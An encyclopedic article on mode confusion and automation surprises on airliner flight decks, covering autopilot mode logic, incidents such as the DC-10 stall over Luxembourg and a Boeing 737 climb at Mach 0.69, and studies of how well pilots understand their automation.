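# Mode confusion and automation surprises on the flight deck

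## What is an autopilot mode, and what is mode confusion?

Mode confusion is a mismatch between what pilots believe an aircraft's automation is doing, or is about to do, and what it actually does. The term comes mainly from airliners, whose autopilots and flight computers have many separate settings, or modes. The mode determines what the automation controls, what target it aims for, and how it responds when a pilot turns a knob or presses a button. Turning the same knob the same way can therefore produce different manoeuvres, depending on the mode. Although engineers write these rules in advance, trained pilots have misread the automation's behaviour for some four decades, and fatal accidents have followed.

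### The equipment

An airliner has several automatic systems that pilots use in combination. The autopilot pitches and banks the aircraft by moving control surfaces on the wings and tail. The flight director calculates the same steering commands and shows them as cues on the pilot's main display, and the pilot follows them by hand or lets the autopilot do so. The autothrottle (autothrust on Airbus aircraft) sets engine thrust. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) covers all of these systems in its guidance to manufacturers, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014).

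The flight-management system (FMS) is the computer that holds the programmed route, altitudes and speeds, and it can steer the aircraft along them for most of a flight. Saving fuel gave airlines a reason to want such equipment. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980), written when jet fuel prices were rising steeply, cited an analysis of one large US carrier in which a 3% fuel saving could have raised profits by 23%.

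*Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reproduces a NASA diagram that splits the flight guidance system into mode logic and control laws. The mode logic uses button presses, FMS data and sensor readings to determine which modes are active. The control laws then compute how far the aircraft should pitch and bank. Mode confusion concerns the mode logic, and it can occur while the control laws are accurately flying the aircraft towards a target the crew did not want.

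Pilots give their instructions in two places. The mode control panel (flight control unit on Airbus aircraft) is a strip of knobs and buttons below the windscreen, within reach of both pilots. A pilot dials in a speed, heading, altitude or rate of climb and presses the button for a mode that will achieve it. The keyboard unit is a small screen with keys on which pilots type the route into the FMS, or "program" it. The human-factors researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods describe how the two differ in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), a NASA report that gathers their early papers. A mode selected on the panel generally captures and holds one target until the pilot changes it, whereas in lateral navigation (LNAV) and vertical navigation (VNAV), the FMS works through a sequence of targets with no further action from the crew. Pilots tend to prefer the panel near an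 airport, where air traffic controllers change their instructions often, and LNAV and VNAV in the long, predictable stretches of a flight.

The modes appear on the flight mode annunciator, a line of short codes on the main flight display. It shows the engaged modes, which control the aircraft now, and the armed modes, which will take over when a certain condition is met. The US airworthiness rule 14 C.F.R. § 25.1329 requires manufacturers to indicate the current mode, armed modes, transitions and reversions (automatic drops to another mode). It does not allow the position of a selector switch to serve as the indication, which makes sense because the mode may have changed since anyone last touched the switch.

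### One climb, step by step

Suppose an aircraft is flying level at 10,000 feet with the autopilot and autothrottle on, and a controller clears it to 16,000 feet. The pilot turns the altitude knob to 16,000 and presses the button for flight level change, a mode that climbs or descends to the altitude on the panel. Labels and details differ between manufacturers, but a typical sequence on the annunciator runs like this:

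| Moment | Engaged vertical mode | Armed vertical mode | What holds the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level at 10,000 feet | ALT (altitude hold) | none | engine thrust |
| Pilot presses the button | FLC (flight level change) | ALTS (altitude select) | the aircraft's pitch |
| Approaching 16,000 feet | ALTS | ALT | engine thrust |
| Level at 16,000 feet | ALT | none | engine thrust |

In the climb, the autothrottle sets a fixed, high thrust and the autopilot holds the chosen speed by raising or lowering the nose. If the speed drops, the autopilot lowers the nose slightly. Altitude select stays armed until the aircraft nears 16,000 feet, then engages and gradually levels it off. At that point the autothrottle takes over holding the speed, and altitude hold engages once the aircraft is level. Many displays highlight a mode change for a few seconds. On the equipment described in *Flight Director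 Modes*, a manual from the avionics maker Garmin, the armed code moves from the armed field, where it was white, to the active field, where it appears in inverse green and black for ten seconds.

The pilot turned one knob and pressed one button at the start. Perhaps three minutes later, at the top of the climb, the modes changed without the pilot touching the panel. These are indirect mode changes, because the pilot wanted the outcome and set up the conditions for it but did not command each change as it happened. Airline crews fly this sequence, or one much like it, on nearly every trip.

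A typical transport aircraft has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes, according to a 2004 count by Boeing researchers that Rosenkrans quotes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics It Ought to Be in Pictures* (2000) lists 41 for a single Airbus type: 11 autothrust modes, 17 vertical, 10 lateral and three combined ones for landing. The counts probably differ partly because of what each author treated as a separate mode. The combinations matter more than the total. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) defines a mode as a system's "manner of behavior" and points out that each subsystem has its own set, so the status of the whole system is a vector of all the active modes. If every thrust mode on the Airbus list could be combined with every vertical and lateral mode, there would be 11 × 17 × 10 = 1,870 combinations. The mode logic excludes many of them,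 and most crews will meet only a small fraction. Pilots still have a wide choice, and Sarter and Woods counted at least five ways they could change altitude.

### From the word processor to the flight deck

Much of the early research on mode problems dealt with simpler devices than autopilots, such as word processors. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode, taken while the system is in another. In the text editor vi, for example, pressing the letter d twice types two letters in one mode and deletes a whole line in the other. Donald Norman, a cognitive psychologist, listed mode error in 1981 as a basic kind of slip, and ironically advised anyone who wanted more such errors to "change the rules" from one mode to the next. The textbook *Behind Human Error*, in its chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, adds that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of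 the mode and a device that responds differently to the same input depending on the mode. Removing either condition prevents the error, so the problem has concerned both trainers and designers.

The same mistake is possible on a flight deck, where the consequences can be more serious. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner on which pilots enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle through one display, and a separate mode setting determines how the number is interpreted. A descent of 2,500 feet a minute and one of 2.5 degrees look almost alike on the display, though they are hard to confuse when spoken aloud. At 140 knots, a common speed on final approach, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 620 feet a minute, so a pilot who enters that angle while in vertical speed mode will descend about four times as fast as intended.

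Wiener and Curry raised part of the problem in 1980, though they worried mainly about malfunctions. Autopilots of the time could fail so gently that a crew might not notice until the aircraft was far off its path. Their first guideline for automatic control was that its operation should be "easily interpretable or understandable by the operator", so that crews could detect and diagnose faults. They also asked whether a system that changes its own configuration should do so at once and inform the crew, or wait for the crew's acknowledgment, and whether it should give a reason. Those questions also apply when the system is working correctly.

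By the end of the 1980s, airlines were flying "glass cockpits", flight decks with computer screens in place of most dials, and crews could be puzzled by automation that was working properly. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported on three years of work with Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. Wiener often summed up the crews' difficulty in three questions: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? FlightGlobal, the aviation news outlet, reported aircrew folklore that "what's it doing now?" had become the most frequent remark between pilots. Sarter and Woods added a fourth question, "How in the world did we get into that mode?", which became the title of a paper they published in 1995.

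That last question rarely needs asking about a word processor, because the answer is nearly always that the user pressed something. This difference explains why Sarter and Woods thought Norman's concept too narrow for the flight deck. A word processor does nothing until somebody types, so a wrong belief about its mode is harmless until the user acts on it. An airliner's automation keeps flying the aircraft, and it can change mode when the aircraft reaches a target or when built-in protection responds to an unsafe speed. The other pilot may also have changed the setting. A crew can therefore go wrong by doing nothing, because they don't notice when they need to intervene. A mistaken entry may also have no visible effect for hours.

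Sarter and Woods therefore shifted the emphasis from the wrong action to mode awareness, meaning how well a person supervising automation can follow what it is doing and anticipate what it will do next. Anticipation was the new element in this definition. In their account, the annunciator codes are only raw data, and a pilot needs a sound mental model (a working understanding of how the modes behave and connect) to infer from them what the aircraft will do. In the climb above, a pilot who reads FLC correctly but does not expect ALTS to replace it has only part of mode awareness.

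### Confusion and surprise

Writers often use these terms interchangeably, but they mean different things. Mode awareness is a matter of degree. Mode confusion is the state of a pilot who has a wrong belief about the automation. Rosenkrans takes a definition from a 2003 paper on the analysis of mode logic that includes two forms of confusion: the crew believes the system is in a different mode from the actual one, or knows the mode but poorly understands how it behaves. Degani and colleagues distinguish a further difficulty, which is predicting what the next mode change will bring.

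A mode error, in Norman's sense, is an action, and it can happen without mode confusion. A pilot who would name the right mode if asked can still use the wrong control out of habit. A confused crew that takes no action has not made a mode error, though its confusion may still lead to trouble.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, use the term "automation surprise" for events in which crews are surprised by what the automatic systems do or fail to do. In their account, the crew's understanding first diverges from the real settings, perhaps through a mistaken entry or an indirect mode change. Nothing may look wrong until the aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun to descend, or through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and the crew discovers the discrepancy. Mode confusion therefore often ends in a surprise,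 and safety depends on how much height and time remain when it does. Some surprises involve no mode confusion, as when a sensor fails.

### Fixed rules, and who can read them

The automation is deterministic, meaning that its present state and its inputs fix its next state. If *s* is the vector of active modes, together with any targets and data the computers have stored, and *u* is everything that arrives from pilots, sensors and other systems, then the next state is *f*(*s*, *u*). Engineers specified *f* completely before the aircraft flew, and the automation does not learn in service. Two climbs can still look different because the inputs include airspeed and rate of climb, which vary with the wind and the weight of the aircraft. A pilot also does not see every input at the moment it matters.

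A system is legible in principle if someone with the specification and enough time can work out what it will do. It is legible in use if the operator can work this out during operation, with the information on the flight deck and the attention that other tasks leave free. Mode logic is legible in principle almost by construction, and engineers can even use software to search a model of it for unwanted behaviour. Whether it is legible in use is an empirical question about pilots, displays and training. The Boeing researchers whom Rosenkrans quotes wrote that the complex rules behind VNAV and other modes sometimes make it hard for pilots to anticipate the flight path.

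The annunciator shows only a mode's name, so pilots must remember how the mode behaves. In Rosenkrans's article, the captain of a Boeing 757 recalls a descent in which flight level change (FLC) gave no protection for the altitude restrictions further along the approach. A pilot has to know this already, because the letters FLC don't indicate it. Woods and Sarter argue that the mental work of following the automation grows with the pace and trouble of a flight, so it peaks when the crew has the least attention to spare. Investigators who reconstruct the events afterwards can consult the specification and don't have to fly the aircraft. Woods and Sarter list a remark that investigators tend to make: "All of the necessary data was available". Even when this is true, it is little evidence of what the crew could have worked out at the time, so researchers have tested pilots' understanding directly,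 in surveys and simulators.

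## How can automation with fixed rules do something its pilots do not expect?

Automation with fixed rules always produces the same result from the same modes, stored data and inputs, but a pilot may still be unable to tell which result is coming. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works on software safety, makes this distinction in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). If operators give the same input twice and get different results for a reason unrelated to their actions, the automation is inconsistent from their point of view "even though it is deterministic".

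In the 1990s Leveson and colleagues drew on Sarter and Woods's studies of pilots to catalogue the design features that tend to cause mode confusion. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, lists six: ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode changes, limits on the operator's authority, unintended side effects and a lack of feedback. None of these is a malfunction, and one event can involve several. Most of them exist for a reason. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, by Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), points out that side effects often give pilots useful shortcuts, such as switching the system on when they select one of its functions. The absence of such a shortcut could confuse a pilot who expects it. Finding one of these features is therefore a reason to examine the design,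 but it doesn't show that pilots will make mistakes.

### One entry, two meanings

An interface is ambiguous when the same entry or message means different things in different modes. The best-known case is the display that accepts either a vertical speed or a flight path angle, and Leveson describes how a crew can end up in the wrong mode without touching the vertical controls. On the Airbus A320, a single button switched the lateral reference from track to heading and the vertical reference from flight path angle to vertical speed. A crew flying by track and angle might press it because a controller had started giving them headings. If they then entered "33", meaning 3.3 degrees, the aircraft would descend at 3,300 feet a minute. Leveson gives this sequence as a suspected cause of a crash into a mountain.

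A machine's messages can also be ambiguous. Leveson gives the example of an operating theatre device that had a warm-up mode and a normal mode but did not display which one it was in. Adjusting either of two settings put it back into warm-up. Four alarm conditions shared two messages, and each message's meaning depended on the mode, so the staff had to infer which fault the machine had detected.

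### The same request, a different result

Inconsistency does more harm on an automated flight deck than it might elsewhere, because pilots there choose where to look partly by what they expect to change. Pilots of older aircraft learned to repeatedly scan a fixed set of instruments. According to Leveson, some A320 pilots reported that they no longer did this and instead watched the displays where they expected something to happen. They could go a long time without checking a value they expected to stay constant.

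One example is the protection against steep turns at high altitude. In thin air an airliner has little thrust to spare, and banking steeply increases drag. According to a 2007 Boeing presentation quoted by Rosenkrans, LNAV continuously limits the bank angle to what the available thrust can sustain. Heading select instead uses the maximum bank that the pilots last set with a selector, which may be suited to low altitude. A crew that leaves LNAV to steer around a storm therefore loses the protection just as it begins to manoeuvre. Boeing mentioned the common precaution of setting the selector to 10 degrees in cruise.

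Similarly, VNAV can observe the altitude restrictions in the programmed route, but flight level change ignored them in the Boeing 757 descent that Rosenkrans reports. In February 2007, the aircraft was at 10,000 feet when a controller cleared it for its approach, and it had to stay at or above that altitude until it passed a certain point on the approach. The first officer set 6,100 feet on the panel and selected flight level change. The aircraft was at about 9,400 feet, slightly short of that point, when the captain told the first officer to pull up. The captain had been checking the FMS programming, which included the restriction.

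Even two messages that look like matching instructions can be inconsistent. In the descent system that Rodriguez and colleagues modelled, "ADD DRAG" appeared when the aircraft was more than five knots too fast, and the pilot then had to extend the speed brakes. "REDUCE DRAG" appeared when it was more than five knots too slow, but the pilot did not need to do anything, because the automation would add thrust once the speed was ten knots low. Rodriguez and colleagues based their model on a pilot's guide to the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 but made up much of the detail, so it illustrates the flaw without showing that the real aircraft had it.

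### One action, a second effect

A pilot's action can have the intended effect and also one the pilot did not expect. Crews often program an approach into the FMS as soon as a controller assigns a runway, because they will be busy later. If the controller then changes the runway and the pilot enters the new one, the A320's automation deletes all the altitude and speed restrictions entered earlier, even though some may still apply. A designer could defend this rule, because restrictions for one approach may be wrong for another. Sarter and Woods found in a simulator that experienced pilots did not know about the rule.

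A side effect can also cross from one system to another. On 11 November 1979 an Aeromexico DC-10 stalled while climbing over Luxembourg. The autothrottle had been holding a set engine speed, known as N1, and the autopilot had been holding the airspeed by adjusting the aircraft's pitch. The captain then dialled 320 knots into the autothrottle's speed window. In the account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that Rosenkrans quotes, the captain may also have pulled the knob, intentionally or not, and the rest would have followed automatically:

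1. Pulling the knob switched the autothrottle from holding engine speed to holding airspeed.
2. That change disengaged the autopilot's airspeed mode, presumably because two systems should not control the same thing at once.
3. The autopilot reverted to vertical speed mode and began to hold a preselected rate of climb.
4. The engines produce less thrust in thinner air, and eventually they could not sustain that rate. The autopilot kept raising the nose to maintain it, which slowed the aircraft further.

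The NTSB wrote that the captain "may have" pulled the knob, so the trigger is inferred. The automation's response is easier to establish because it was part of the design. Each rule is reasonable alone, but together they turned a small movement of a thrust control into a change in how the autopilot controlled the nose, and left nothing to stop the speed from falling.

### Changes that nobody commanded

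In the DC-10, a pilot's action started the sequence, but a mode can also change without one. Leveson lists four ways a mode can change. The pilot may select it directly. The pilot may enter a target, such as a new altitude, that changes the mode always or only in certain conditions. The aircraft may reach a state that triggers a change without any pilot action. Or the pilot may select one mode and get another because of the state of the automation or the aircraft at that moment.

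Some of these changes are meant to prevent what happened over Luxembourg. On some airliners, vertical speed mode reverts to level change (called flight level change on other types) when the airspeed leaves its permitted range. Suppose a pilot selects a climb of 2,000 feet a minute and the aircraft climbs too high for the engines to sustain that rate. The speed falls to its lower limit, and the autopilot switches to level change and lowers the nose to hold the speed. The aircraft then climbs at whatever rate the thrust allows. The same switch can happen in a steep descent, when the speed reaches its upper limit even with the engines at idle. The autopilot then raises the nose, and a crew trying to lose height quickly finds the descent getting shallower, although nobody has touched the panel.

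This reversion also limits the operator's authority, since the automation gives up the rate the pilot asked for to protect the speed. Joshi and colleagues describe two dangers of such limits. The limits may block a manoeuvre that the crew needs in an extreme situation, and they may mislead a crew that doesn't know whether they are in force, particularly if they apply in most modes but not all. A milder problem is that many systems ignore a button press that has no meaning in the current mode, and a pilot who gets no sign of the rejection may assume that the system accepted it.

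The mode that the automation reverts to also differs from one system to another. Garmin's *Automatic Reversion to Pitch Hold Mode* specifies that VNAV gives way to pitch hold, which keeps the nose at a fixed angle, if the aircraft strays more than 200 feet from its vertical path during an overspeed. The new mode may also need a target, which the automation has to supply. Airbus' *Inappropriate V/S Target during Autoflight Mode Reversion* describes two flights whose crews had abandoned a landing and were climbing away when the guidance reverted to vertical speed mode. It reused the vertical speed that the crew had selected earlier, during the approach, so the autopilot pitched the aircraft down with the engines at high thrust. The software had followed its rules, but Airbus has since changed the system to prevent this, which suggests that its engineers had not wanted the result either.

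Small disturbances can also cause a mode change. In December 2007 the captain of a Boeing 737-700 was turning to a heading of 325 degrees, with heading select and vertical speed engaged. At a heading of about 300 degrees, the aircraft flew through another aircraft's wake. The lateral mode changed to control wheel steering, in which the autopilot holds the bank the pilot sets with the control wheel instead of turning to a selected heading. On the 737, enough force on the wheel can cause this change, which may be what happened in the turbulence. Neither pilot noticed. The aircraft turned through the assigned heading and was about 70 degrees off course when a controller intervened. At a bank of 25 degrees and 400 knots, both plausible for that stage of a climb, a turn of 70 degrees takes about a minute.

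A DC-9 crew reported a similar event from February of that year. While cleaning the controls with a wet wipe at 34,000 feet, the first officer knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb mode. Light turbulence hid the slow climb until an alert sounded at 34,250 feet. Both accounts come from NASA's voluntary reporting system, so they rest on what the captains remembered and chose to write. In both, turbulence made the aircraft's change in motion harder to feel.

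### Feedback that is missing or out of sight

The 737's annunciator would normally have shown the new mode, but some settings change how a system responds without any annunciation. Joshi and colleagues call these "hidden modes". The model that Rodriguez and colleagues built contained one. If the aircraft was descending towards a speed limit and was still too fast 750 feet above the altitude where the limit began, the automation levelled off until the speed was three knots below the limit, then resumed the descent. A message appeared on the keyboard unit, but the annunciator displayed the same codes before, during and after the interruption.

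In other cases the information exists, but the pilot who needs it cannot easily see it. Leveson describes an example on the A320, where each pilot's display showed the state of only that pilot's own flight director, although the automation's vertical behaviour depended on both. On an approach to Bangalore, the pilot flying switched off one flight director and assumed that the other pilot would switch off the second. With both off, the autothrust would have held the speed, but the second stayed on. When a pilot then selected a lower altitude, the automation entered a descent mode that held the engines at idle. The aircraft crashed short of the runway, and Leveson counts the missing indication as one of several factors.

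### A climb at Mach 0.69

Automation can surprise pilots without a hidden mode or a disturbance, as it did on a Virgin Australia Boeing 737-800 that left Adelaide for Brisbane on the morning of 7 November 2014. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed the flight in *Operational event involving a Boeing 737, VH-VUR, near Renmark, South Australia* (2015).

The aircraft was climbing in VNAV at 280 knots. At about 25,000 feet the captain selected level change, possibly to manage the climb through some turbulence, and kept the speed at 280. The crew meant to return to VNAV afterwards but forgot. At about 26,500 feet the automation switched from holding a constant airspeed to holding a constant Mach number (the aircraft's speed divided by the local speed of sound), as it normally does in level change. It held 0.69, the Mach number that matched 280 knots at that height, for the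 rest of the climb.

Pilots read their speed from an instrument that measures the extra pressure of the oncoming air. At a given Mach number *M*, this extra pressure *q* is a fixed fraction of the surrounding air pressure *p*:

*q* = *p* × [(1 + 0.2*M*²)^3.5 − 1]

For Mach 0.69 the bracket comes to 0.375. As the aircraft climbs, *p* falls and *q* falls in proportion. The instrument converts *q* into knots as though the aircraft were at sea level, where the standard pressure *p*₀ is 1,013 hectopascals (hPa):

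indicated airspeed = 661.5 × √(5 × [(*q*/*p*₀ + 1)^(2/7) − 1])

At 39,000 feet in a standard atmosphere *p* is 197 hPa, so *q* is 74 hPa and the indicated airspeed is 211 knots. The aircraft's true airspeed fell only from about 413 knots to 396. But lift depends mainly on *q*, which had dropped by 44%, so the margin above the stall shrank with the indicated speed. The ATSB found from the recorded data that VNAV would have held 280 knots up to about 32,000 feet and then Mach 0.77.

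| Altitude | Air pressure | Indicated airspeed at Mach 0.69 | Indicated airspeed in the VNAV climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,500 feet | 352 hPa | 279 knots | 280 knots |
| 30,000 feet | 301 hPa | 259 knots | 280 knots |
| 35,000 feet | 238 hPa | 231 knots | 261 knots |
| 39,000 feet | 197 hPa | 211 knots | 238 knots |

(The first row comes out at 279 because 0.69 is a rounded figure.)

The speed fell for about eight minutes, at roughly eight or nine knots a minute. As the aircraft levelled off at 39,000 feet, the captain noticed that the speed marker had reached the top of an amber bar on the display, at about 216 knots. The bar marks the minimum manoeuvre speed, below which the aircraft cannot turn or pull up normally without risking the shaking that precedes a stall. The captain selected Mach 0.77 on the panel and the aircraft accelerated. The lowest recorded speed was about 211 knots, as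 the calculation predicts.

Nothing had failed, and the annunciator had been right throughout. It would have shown N1 and MCP SPD, whereas in VNAV it would have shown N1 and VNAV SPD. Neither pair of codes indicates the altitude at which the automation will switch to a Mach number, or which Mach number it will use. The two modes had behaved identically up to 26,500 feet, so a normal speed at the crew's last check was little guide to the speed at the next one. The crew mentioned sun glare, radio calls, cabin matters and nearby traffic as distractions, and both pilots had eaten breakfast during the climb. They were still some way from disaster, because a spoken low-speed warning and a device that shakes the control column would have come next, and under some conditions the automation lowers the nose by itself.

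The same thing had happened 22 months earlier on another of the airline's 737s, as ATSB's *Operational event involving a Boeing 737, VH-VUZ, near Launceston, Tasmania* (2014) describes. That crew also selected level change, at 250 knots, and forgot to go back to VNAV. The automation switched to Mach 0.62 at about 26,000 feet, and the speed fell to 201 knots, six below the minimum manoeuvre speed, before the crew recovered. Virgin Australia then required its pilots to announce every change on the annunciator. The rule is sensible but offers little help when pilots forget to make a change, because no new code appears for them to announce.

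### Rules, states and combinations

An engineer with the specification could have predicted the 737's speed at every height in that climb. The pilots would have needed to know the rule about Mach numbers and be aware that level change was still engaged to do the same.

Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, show that knowing the rules may not be enough even for a machine much simpler than an airliner. Degani had set a car's cruise control at 40 miles per hour in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, drove at 60 for about ten miles, and forgot the setting. At his exit he lifted his foot, expecting the car to coast. The cruise control took over just below 40, and the jolt made him lose control of the car on a curve. The switches were in the same position as if he had never set a speed, and no light showed the difference. A driver who knew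 the rules perfectly but had forgotten setting a speed could not have worked out from the car whether it would coast or hold 40.

An airliner displays much more of its state than that car did, but the pilot has to gather it from several places. Joshi and colleagues analysed the button that turns a flight director on and off in a representative flight guidance system. Its effect on the mode annunciations depends on five yes-or-no facts: whether the annunciations are already on, whether this pilot's flight director is on, whether the other pilot's is on, whether the autopilot is engaged, and whether the aircraft is flying too fast. Pressing the button turns the annunciations off in only one of the 32 theoretically possible combinations. The pilot can learn four of the facts from the nearest display or an alarm, but the state of the other pilot's flight director appears only on the other pilot's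 display. Joshi and colleagues thought this gap was probably unimportant. They also reported that the people who wrote the specification had found it difficult to predict what the button would do without formal analysis, in which software checks the logic mathematically.

The rule for that button fits into a sentence or two. Each further yes-or-no condition would lengthen it by a few words but double the number of combinations. Similarly, a twelfth autothrust mode on the Airbus type with up to 1,870 combinations would give pilots one more item to learn but add up to 170 combinations, one for each pairing of a vertical and a lateral mode. Routine flights use the same few combinations, so pilots get plenty of practice with some parts of the system and almost none with others.

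## How well do experienced pilots understand the automation they fly?

Airline pilots generally handle their automation well on ordinary flights, but many cannot say what it will do in less common situations. Researchers have studied this with questionnaires and simulator sessions, and by asking pilots to explain puzzling events.

### What pilots reported

Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 crews in 1986 and 1987, asking pilots to rate statements from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". According to Sarter and Woods's reading of his results, about 55% of the pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. About 20% agreed that they still did not understand some of the FMS's modes and features.

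Ratings like these don't show what the surprises were. In a study published in 1992, Sarter and Woods therefore sent the same two statements to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and asked them to describe as many actual surprises as they could. Only 135 pilots (about 15%) replied, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to do so. Respondents averaged 944 hours on the type. Among them, 67% agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that there were modes they did not understand. Sarter and Woods thought this basically replicated Wiener's results, although the second figure is more than twice his.

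Pilots with more time on the 737 reported fewer gaps in their understanding of its automation. Among those with under 1,200 hours on the type, 51% agreed that there were modes they did not understand and 28% disagreed. Among those with more hours, 67% disagreed. A questionnaire can't show whether experience had improved pilots' understanding or only made them more confident.

The pilots' descriptions were more informative than their ratings. Sarter and Woods sorted about 200 of them into types:

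| What the pilots described | Reports |
|---|---|
| The FMS rejected an entry on the keyboard unit | 54 |
| How VNAV calculates and follows its path | 38 |
| Mode changes that nobody commanded | 28 |
| Rarely used modes and features | 14 |
| Switching between VNAV and the panel's descent modes | 11 |
| Flight director cues that seemed wrong or abrupt | 11 |
| Keeping track of which target was in force | 10 |
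| Too many ways to do the same task | 10 |
| New values that did not carry over to related FMS pages | 9 |
| VNAV's speed descent, a rarely used variant | 8 |
| An approach mode that would not disengage | 6 |
| Partial failures of the system | 3 |

The largest number is partly due to the timing of the survey, when the airline was running three versions of the FMS software and each needed a different format for the same altitude restriction. The message "Invalid Entry" did not help pilots find the right one. The VNAV reports point to a more basic problem, because 25 of the 38 came from pilots who could not picture the path the FMS had calculated and so could not tell whether the aircraft was following it properly.

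One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000 and they did not change the cruise altitude stored in the FMS. When they reached the point where VNAV should have started the descent, the aircraft stayed level, even though the display showed that point correctly and the autopilot and autothrottle were on. By the time the pilots had worked out why, the speed had dropped from 280 knots to 190. They started the descent themselves, and the FMS then commanded a dive at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path. The aircraft reached its maximum permitted speed, and the dive set off an alert at air traffic control.

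Pilots can also miss the same descent by forgetting to set a lower altitude on the mode control panel. VNAV will not descend past the altitude set there, so the aircraft stays at cruising height and its speed falls. Some pilots told Sarter and Woods that they had not realised that the panel overrides the programmed route. Boeing researchers found a closely related misunderstanding more than a decade later. In a 2004 report quoted by AeroSafety World (2008), they wrote that some pilots wrongly assume that all vertical navigation modes always take their altitude targets from the flight plan.

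Attitudes hardly changed in the decade after Wiener's survey. For *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward sent 2,909 questionnaires to 757 and 767 pilots at a different US airline in autumn 1998 and received 562 usable replies. Fifteen of the questionnaire's 16 statements came from Wiener. The pilots had a median of 2,570 hours on the type, compared with 1,100 in the second phase of Wiener's study, but were only slightly more positive about the automation.

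### A simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco

On a questionnaire, pilots can only report gaps in their knowledge that they have noticed. To find the others, Sarter and Woods first watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300 over fifteen simulator sessions. The crews soon mastered the basic operations, and their later mistakes mostly concerned how the parts of the system worked together. Sarter and Woods then designed an experiment, published in 1994, in which every pilot had to handle the situations that had caused trouble.

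Of the twenty airline pilots who volunteered, fourteen had flown glass cockpits for an average of 1,011 hours, and six were about to finish training on the 737-300. Each flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco on a trainer that had the real instruments and controls but did not move. An instructor played both the other pilot and the controller, and an observer recorded what the pilot did. In quiet moments the researchers asked what the automation would do next, or how the pilot would handle an event that there was no time to simulate.

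Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The less routine questions went much worse. One of them concerned abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots, and the answer depends on how the autothrottle works on the runway:

1. The pilot moves the thrust levers part of the way forward and presses a button on them. The autothrottle enters N1 mode and pushes the levers on to takeoff thrust.
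2. It stays in this mode up to 64 knots. If the pilot pulls the levers back and lets go of them, the autothrottle moves them forward again.
3. At 64 knots the mode changes to throttle hold. The autothrottle now leaves the levers where they are, and the pilot can move them freely.

A pilot who abandons the takeoff at 40 knots therefore has to disconnect the autothrottle and pull the levers back. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the autothrottle. They described pulling back the levers, selecting reverse thrust and braking, which is enough above 64 knots. When the researchers asked whether they would also disconnect the autothrottle, three of the sixteen realised what they had missed, and two were unsure and proposed holding the levers back by hand. Four pilots disconnected it at once, but one of them thought this was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise. The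 other three gave both the right action and the reason for it.

The pilots were answering a question and did not have to stop the aircraft. Some objected afterwards that they could have kept hold of the levers, but Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not expect the levers to move would think to do so. The sample was also small and not random. Even if the 20 had been chosen at random from all Boeing 737 pilots, a result of 16 would be compatible with about 56% to 94% of all such pilots making the same omission.

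During the final descent, the researchers also asked the pilots how they would leave the approach mode if a controller told them to turn and change altitude to avoid other traffic. This mode steers the aircraft along the localizer, a radio beam that marks the runway's centreline, and the glideslope, a radio beam that marks the correct descent. Once it has captured both beams, it locks out most of the usual ways of changing to another mode. The three ways to leave it were to press the go-around buttons on the thrust levers, to turn off the autopilot and both flight directors, and to retune the radio that receives the beams.

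Three pilots could name all three ways to cancel the approach mode, three knew two of them, and seven knew none. The remaining seven named at least one method that worked and at least one that did not. Six pilots thought that pressing the approach button again would cancel the mode. Five thought that choosing another vertical mode would replace it, as it does at almost any other time. In the earlier survey, a crew had met this problem in flight when a controller told them to stop descending and turn 90 degrees left. They tried altitude hold and then heading select, but neither would engage, and they eventually turned off all the automatic flight systems.

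The pilots also had trouble predicting what the annunciator would show. When asked which codes would appear during the takeoff roll, five of the 20 named both of the important ones (N1 and throttle hold), twelve named one, and three named none. Only one could predict the entire sequence of indications. Five knew that the go-around mode becomes available below 2,000 feet. Nine could explain how VNAV holds its speed when it descends along a calculated path. A pilot who doesn't know this can't tell a normal response from a faulty one.

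The experienced pilots had learned to engage modes more reliably than the trainees. The six trainees forgot nine times in total to engage a mode after entering a new target, and five of them did so at least once. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots forgot, once each. The experienced pilots were also better at choosing a mode that suited the situation. At low altitude, where there is little time to type, 93% of them chose a panel mode to join a radio course, while most trainees chose LNAV, which required them to create an imaginary point on the keyboard unit.

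Knowledge of the rules improved much less. The two groups differed substantially on only three of the tasks, one of which concerned a rule. None of the trainees knew that vertical speed mode reverts to level change if the selected climb is too steep, and five of the 14 experienced pilots didn't know it either. Sarter and Woods reported no major difference between the groups on the aborted takeoff or the approach mode.

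### The Airbus A320

The 737-300 was an early glass cockpit, and a different design might produce different misunderstandings, so Sarter and Woods then studied the Airbus A320, whose automation has more autonomy and authority. They collected A320 pilots' accounts of surprises, asked them how they monitored the automation, and observed pilots in full-mission simulations of complete flights. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) concluded that a lack of mode awareness is "not simply a pilot problem". They had reached much the same view in a 1998 overview of their research, attributing various problems that crews had in full-mission simulations to the automation's design and the crews' training. In airline service the same breakdowns occurred only occasionally, and most had no significant consequences.

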